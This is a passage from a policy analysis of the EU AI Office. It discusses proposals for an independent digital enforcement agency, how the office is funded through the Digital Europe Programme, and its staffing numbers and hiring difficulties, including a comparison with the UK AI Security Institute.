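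Competition law is also a less reassuring precedent than the slides imply. According to Zenner and Koomen, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine against Google in early 2026, after the competition department had already prepared it. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) recalls 2025 media reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had lobbied to postpone a sanction against Google for fear of endangering a trade truce with the United States. These episodes show that a finished case can still be delayed for political reasons, and the AI Office's largest cases are likely to involve American companies too.

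Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why independence might help. Suppose that enforcing a rule brings the EU a benefit *B*, and that American retaliation would do it greater damage, *D*. If Washington can credibly threaten to retaliate whenever the EU enforces, the Commission does better by not enforcing, because *B − D* is negative. An agency concerned only with enforcement would ignore *D*, so the threat would not change its decision. The EU would still suffer the damage if Washington retaliated anyway, and some governments may well want a politician to weigh that risk.

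Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* argued in September 2025 that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. By March 2026 Bruegel had narrowed its position, recommending an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but finding that a separate one "may be currently unsuitable" for the AI Act. It also cited research in which formal independence improved enforcement only when governments gave up control in practice. A formally independent agency with a compliant board might therefore change very little.

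EU case law is a further obstacle to independence. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has allowed agencies to exercise only clearly defined powers, without the wide discretion that amounts to making policy. A 2014 ruling on the EU's securities regulator relaxed this limit somewhat, and the regulator can now fine companies directly. But deciding whether an AI model poses a systemic risk may involve more open-ended judgement than that regulator's supervision of credit rating agencies. The mostly advisory office that Parliament proposed in 2023 would have raised fewer legal problems, because it would have been given little power.

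Zenner and Koomen propose converting an existing EU executive agency for health and digital programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency, with powers over the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose models. Full independence would come later, through treaty reform. Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, one of the three members who asked in 2024 about a director able to withstand lobbying. Voss said in autumn 2026 that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Political caution, slow procedures or a shortage of specialists could be the cause, and a new agency would directly address only political caution.

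According to Bertuzzi, the Commission and national governments have resisted earlier plans of this kind because they are reluctant to give up regulatory powers. The governments are also reluctant to pay for a new body. Koomen and Zenner want the change to coincide with the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. If the negotiators leave it out, Koomen expects the next opportunity in seven years.

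## Staff and money

The EU fixed its long-term budget for 2021 to 2027 in December 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and had set no money aside for an AI Office. The Commission therefore had to find staff and funds within existing budgets. According to reports of the leaked draft, DG CONNECT would assign the officials, and money reallocated within the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's spending programme for digital technology, would pay for temporary staff and operations.

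The European Commission kept this arrangement in Article 8 of the adopted decision. The officials are DG CONNECT staff who already worked on the subject or are moved from other tasks, "in the light of budgetary constraints". The programme's administrative support money pays for the external staff, who are mostly on fixed-term contracts. Running costs come out of the programme's budget for artificial intelligence, so the office competes for money with the AI projects that budget also funds.

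Article 8 specifies neither the number of staff nor the amount of money. The Commission had probably worked out both before the draft leaked, because it had sent Parliament and the Council a revised financial statement for the AI Act two weeks earlier, on 9 January.

### The separate budget line

The separate budget line that Euractiv mentioned would have been a numbered entry in the EU budget, with an amount that Parliament and the Council approve each year. It would have shown both institutions how much the office received and made it harder for DG CONNECT to spend the money on something else.

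In a December 2023 statement, the Commission promised that a new budget line under the Digital Europe Programme would pay for the extra staff. Its slides of 30 January 2024 also list the "creation of a new budget line".

A month later, the European Commission's *Draft Amending Budget No 1 to the General Budget 2024* (2024) proposed a smaller change. It creates eight new lines for aid to Ukraine but none for the AI Office. For the office, it only adjusts the remarks (notes on what a line's money may pay for) on line 02 01 30 01, which already covered the Digital Europe Programme's support expenditure. The new wording let the Commission recruit the office's staff and pay them from that line. The amendment added no money, since the total for the part of the budget that contains the programme is the same before and after.

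The office therefore got access to a shared budget line instead of its own. The Commission does not seem to have created a separate line later. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), officials still said that money for further posts would come from the programme's support expenditure.

### The first estimate and the governments' questions

In 2021 the Commission expected the AI Act to need only 10 people at EU level, including those working for the European Data Protection Supervisor, because national authorities were to do nearly all the enforcement. After the political deal of December 2023, the Commission raised its estimate to the equivalent of 100 full-time staff from 2025, with 20 in permanent posts and 80 external.

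The Commission said it could have reassigned ten people, but not 100, without endangering other work. It also had a "stable staffing" policy, under which its total staff was not supposed to grow, and its administrative budget could not cover more staff. Paying external staff from a spending programme avoided both limits.

Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the governments that asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and whether the office would have enough staff, according to minutes described by Kroet in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. The Commission replied that the 2021 to 2027 budget had not provided for additional financing. It planned to recruit 80 people from elsewhere and transfer 20 from its own departments. France was concerned about the timetable because the AI Act still lacked formal approval.

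### Counting the staff

When the Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, the planned total had risen to 140, from 100 in January. This was probably not a larger commitment, because the number of outside recruits stayed the same. Kroet (2024) reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* that about 80 of the 140 still had to be recruited. The other 60 or so already worked in the directorate that became the AI Office, and many of them dealt with research funding or innovation.

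The office's total staff is a poor measure of how many people oversee general-purpose models. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units. Regulation and Compliance (unit A2) and AI Safety (unit A3) do most of the enforcement work. The other four cover robotics and research, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health.

Voss complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that the Commission had promised 80 additional people for the AI Act and then spread its staff across all these subjects. Official figures for the safety unit came later. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen gave one in 2026 after Polish member of Parliament Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The table also draws on Transformer's *Hiring struggles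 are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

| Date | Whole office | Staff on the AI Act or advanced models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 100 needed (estimate) | No breakdown | European Commission |
| May 2024 | 140 planned, about 80 still to be recruited | No figure | Kroet |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
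| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | No figure | 36 in the unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| August 2026 | No figure | 71 in the compliance and safety units together | Politis |
| September 2026 | No figure | About 40 in the safety unit | Uuk, citing the New York Times |

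The office took about two years to reach the 140 staff announced in May 2024, and roughly half of its staff are in the two enforcement units. Sources give slightly different figures for the safety unit, perhaps because they treat vacancies or seconded staff differently. Not all of the 71 enforcement staff work on general-purpose models, because the compliance unit also deals with prohibited practices and high-risk systems. Probably between 40 and 71 people oversee the models.

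In January 2024 the Commission estimated that the office would need 100 staff for its tasks under the AI Act, which don't include research funding or health. The two units were still short of that number when enforcement began, although people elsewhere in the office may do some of the Act's work.

### More posts for wider duties

In November 2025 the Commission was planning to hire 53 more people, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They would run a regulatory sandbox and handle the additional AI systems that the 2026 amendment would place under the office. The next month, the Commission told governments that it could fill 15 of the posts by moving staff internally, leaving 38 to fund from the Digital Europe Programme.

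It also estimated that national authorities would need 117 full-time equivalents in total if they kept the same work. Some saving is plausible because one team can avoid much duplication, but the estimate comes from the institution that was asking for the powers.

The Associated Press reported on 31 July 2026 (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*) that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are very likely the 38 posts the Commission had requested. Most were probably still empty then, since Politis reported that about 40 positions in the compliance and safety units would become available during 2027. The new staff will also bring less relief than 38 hires might be expected to, because the Commission requested them to cover new duties rather than to reinforce its existing supervision of models.

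### Why hiring has been difficult

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. The office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But leading AI companies can pay technical staff more than a million dollars a year, and the Commission's fixed pay scales leave it little room to raise its offer to a candidate it particularly wants.

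Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while waiting. Brussels is also a drawback for specialists who could work in London or Paris, which have more AI companies and laboratories.

Commission staff must be EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's AI researchers, including Britons who do not also hold an EU passport. Transformer described pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule required it. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for a legal officer in unit A2, supports Baneth's view, since it encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries but reserves no posts for them.

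The same notice shows how the funding arrangement affects recruitment. The successful candidate gets a one-year contract, including nine months' probation, which the Commission can renew for a maximum of six years in total. Candidates must also pass an EU selection test and work in two official EU languages. A lawyer with a secure position may hesitate to leave it on those terms, and the office will have to replace people just as they become experienced. The Commission could offer permanent posts instead, but it would need places for more officials, which its stable-staffing policy was meant to prevent.

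The office has still attracted some well-qualified people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's early staff included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and Simon Möller from Google.

Senior scientific posts proved harder to fill. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* criticised the office for having neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser after more than 100 days. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

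#### The British comparison

Critics often compare the office with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. In August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cites. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

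The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also credited the institute's freedom from ordinary government procedures at the start. The Commission could copy some of this, but its citizenship requirement and pay scales apply to its staff generally, so DG CONNECT cannot simply waive them for one office.

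The institute has no AI law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on the models, while the AI Office also needs lawyers and case handlers whose work will stand up in court. Voss wrote that Britain had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, comparing more than 150 people at the institute with the 30 or so who worked on the AI Act. Comparing only technical staff is fairer. Most of the 40 people in the EU's safety unit have technical backgrounds, and the institute had about 90 technical staff a year earlier, so the British lead is still large but closer to two to one.

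### How many people would be enough

Voss wanted the compliance and safety units to have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. He based the figure on the 200 people Virkkunen had promised for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, not on an estimate of the AI Office's workload. The units had 71 staff in August 2026, and would have about 110 if the Commission filled all the posts expected in 2027. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

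The Commission can reasonably reply that its own staff are only part of its capacity. It can call on the 60 members of the scientific panel, appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency. It also supervises a fairly small industry. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, and only some of them make models advanced enough to pose systemic risks.

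But outside experts do not solve the shortage, because few people are both qualified to assess the most advanced models and independent of the companies that make them. Christoph considers this group even smaller than the office's own staff. Officials must also decide what the experts should test, judge the results and defend them against a company's lawyers.

According to Uuk, the New York Times concluded in September 2026 that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the Act. It also blamed worries about competitiveness, which more staff would not resolve. The effect of the shortage should be easier to judge if the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, since the safety unit's staff of about 40 would have to work on both while supervising every other developer.
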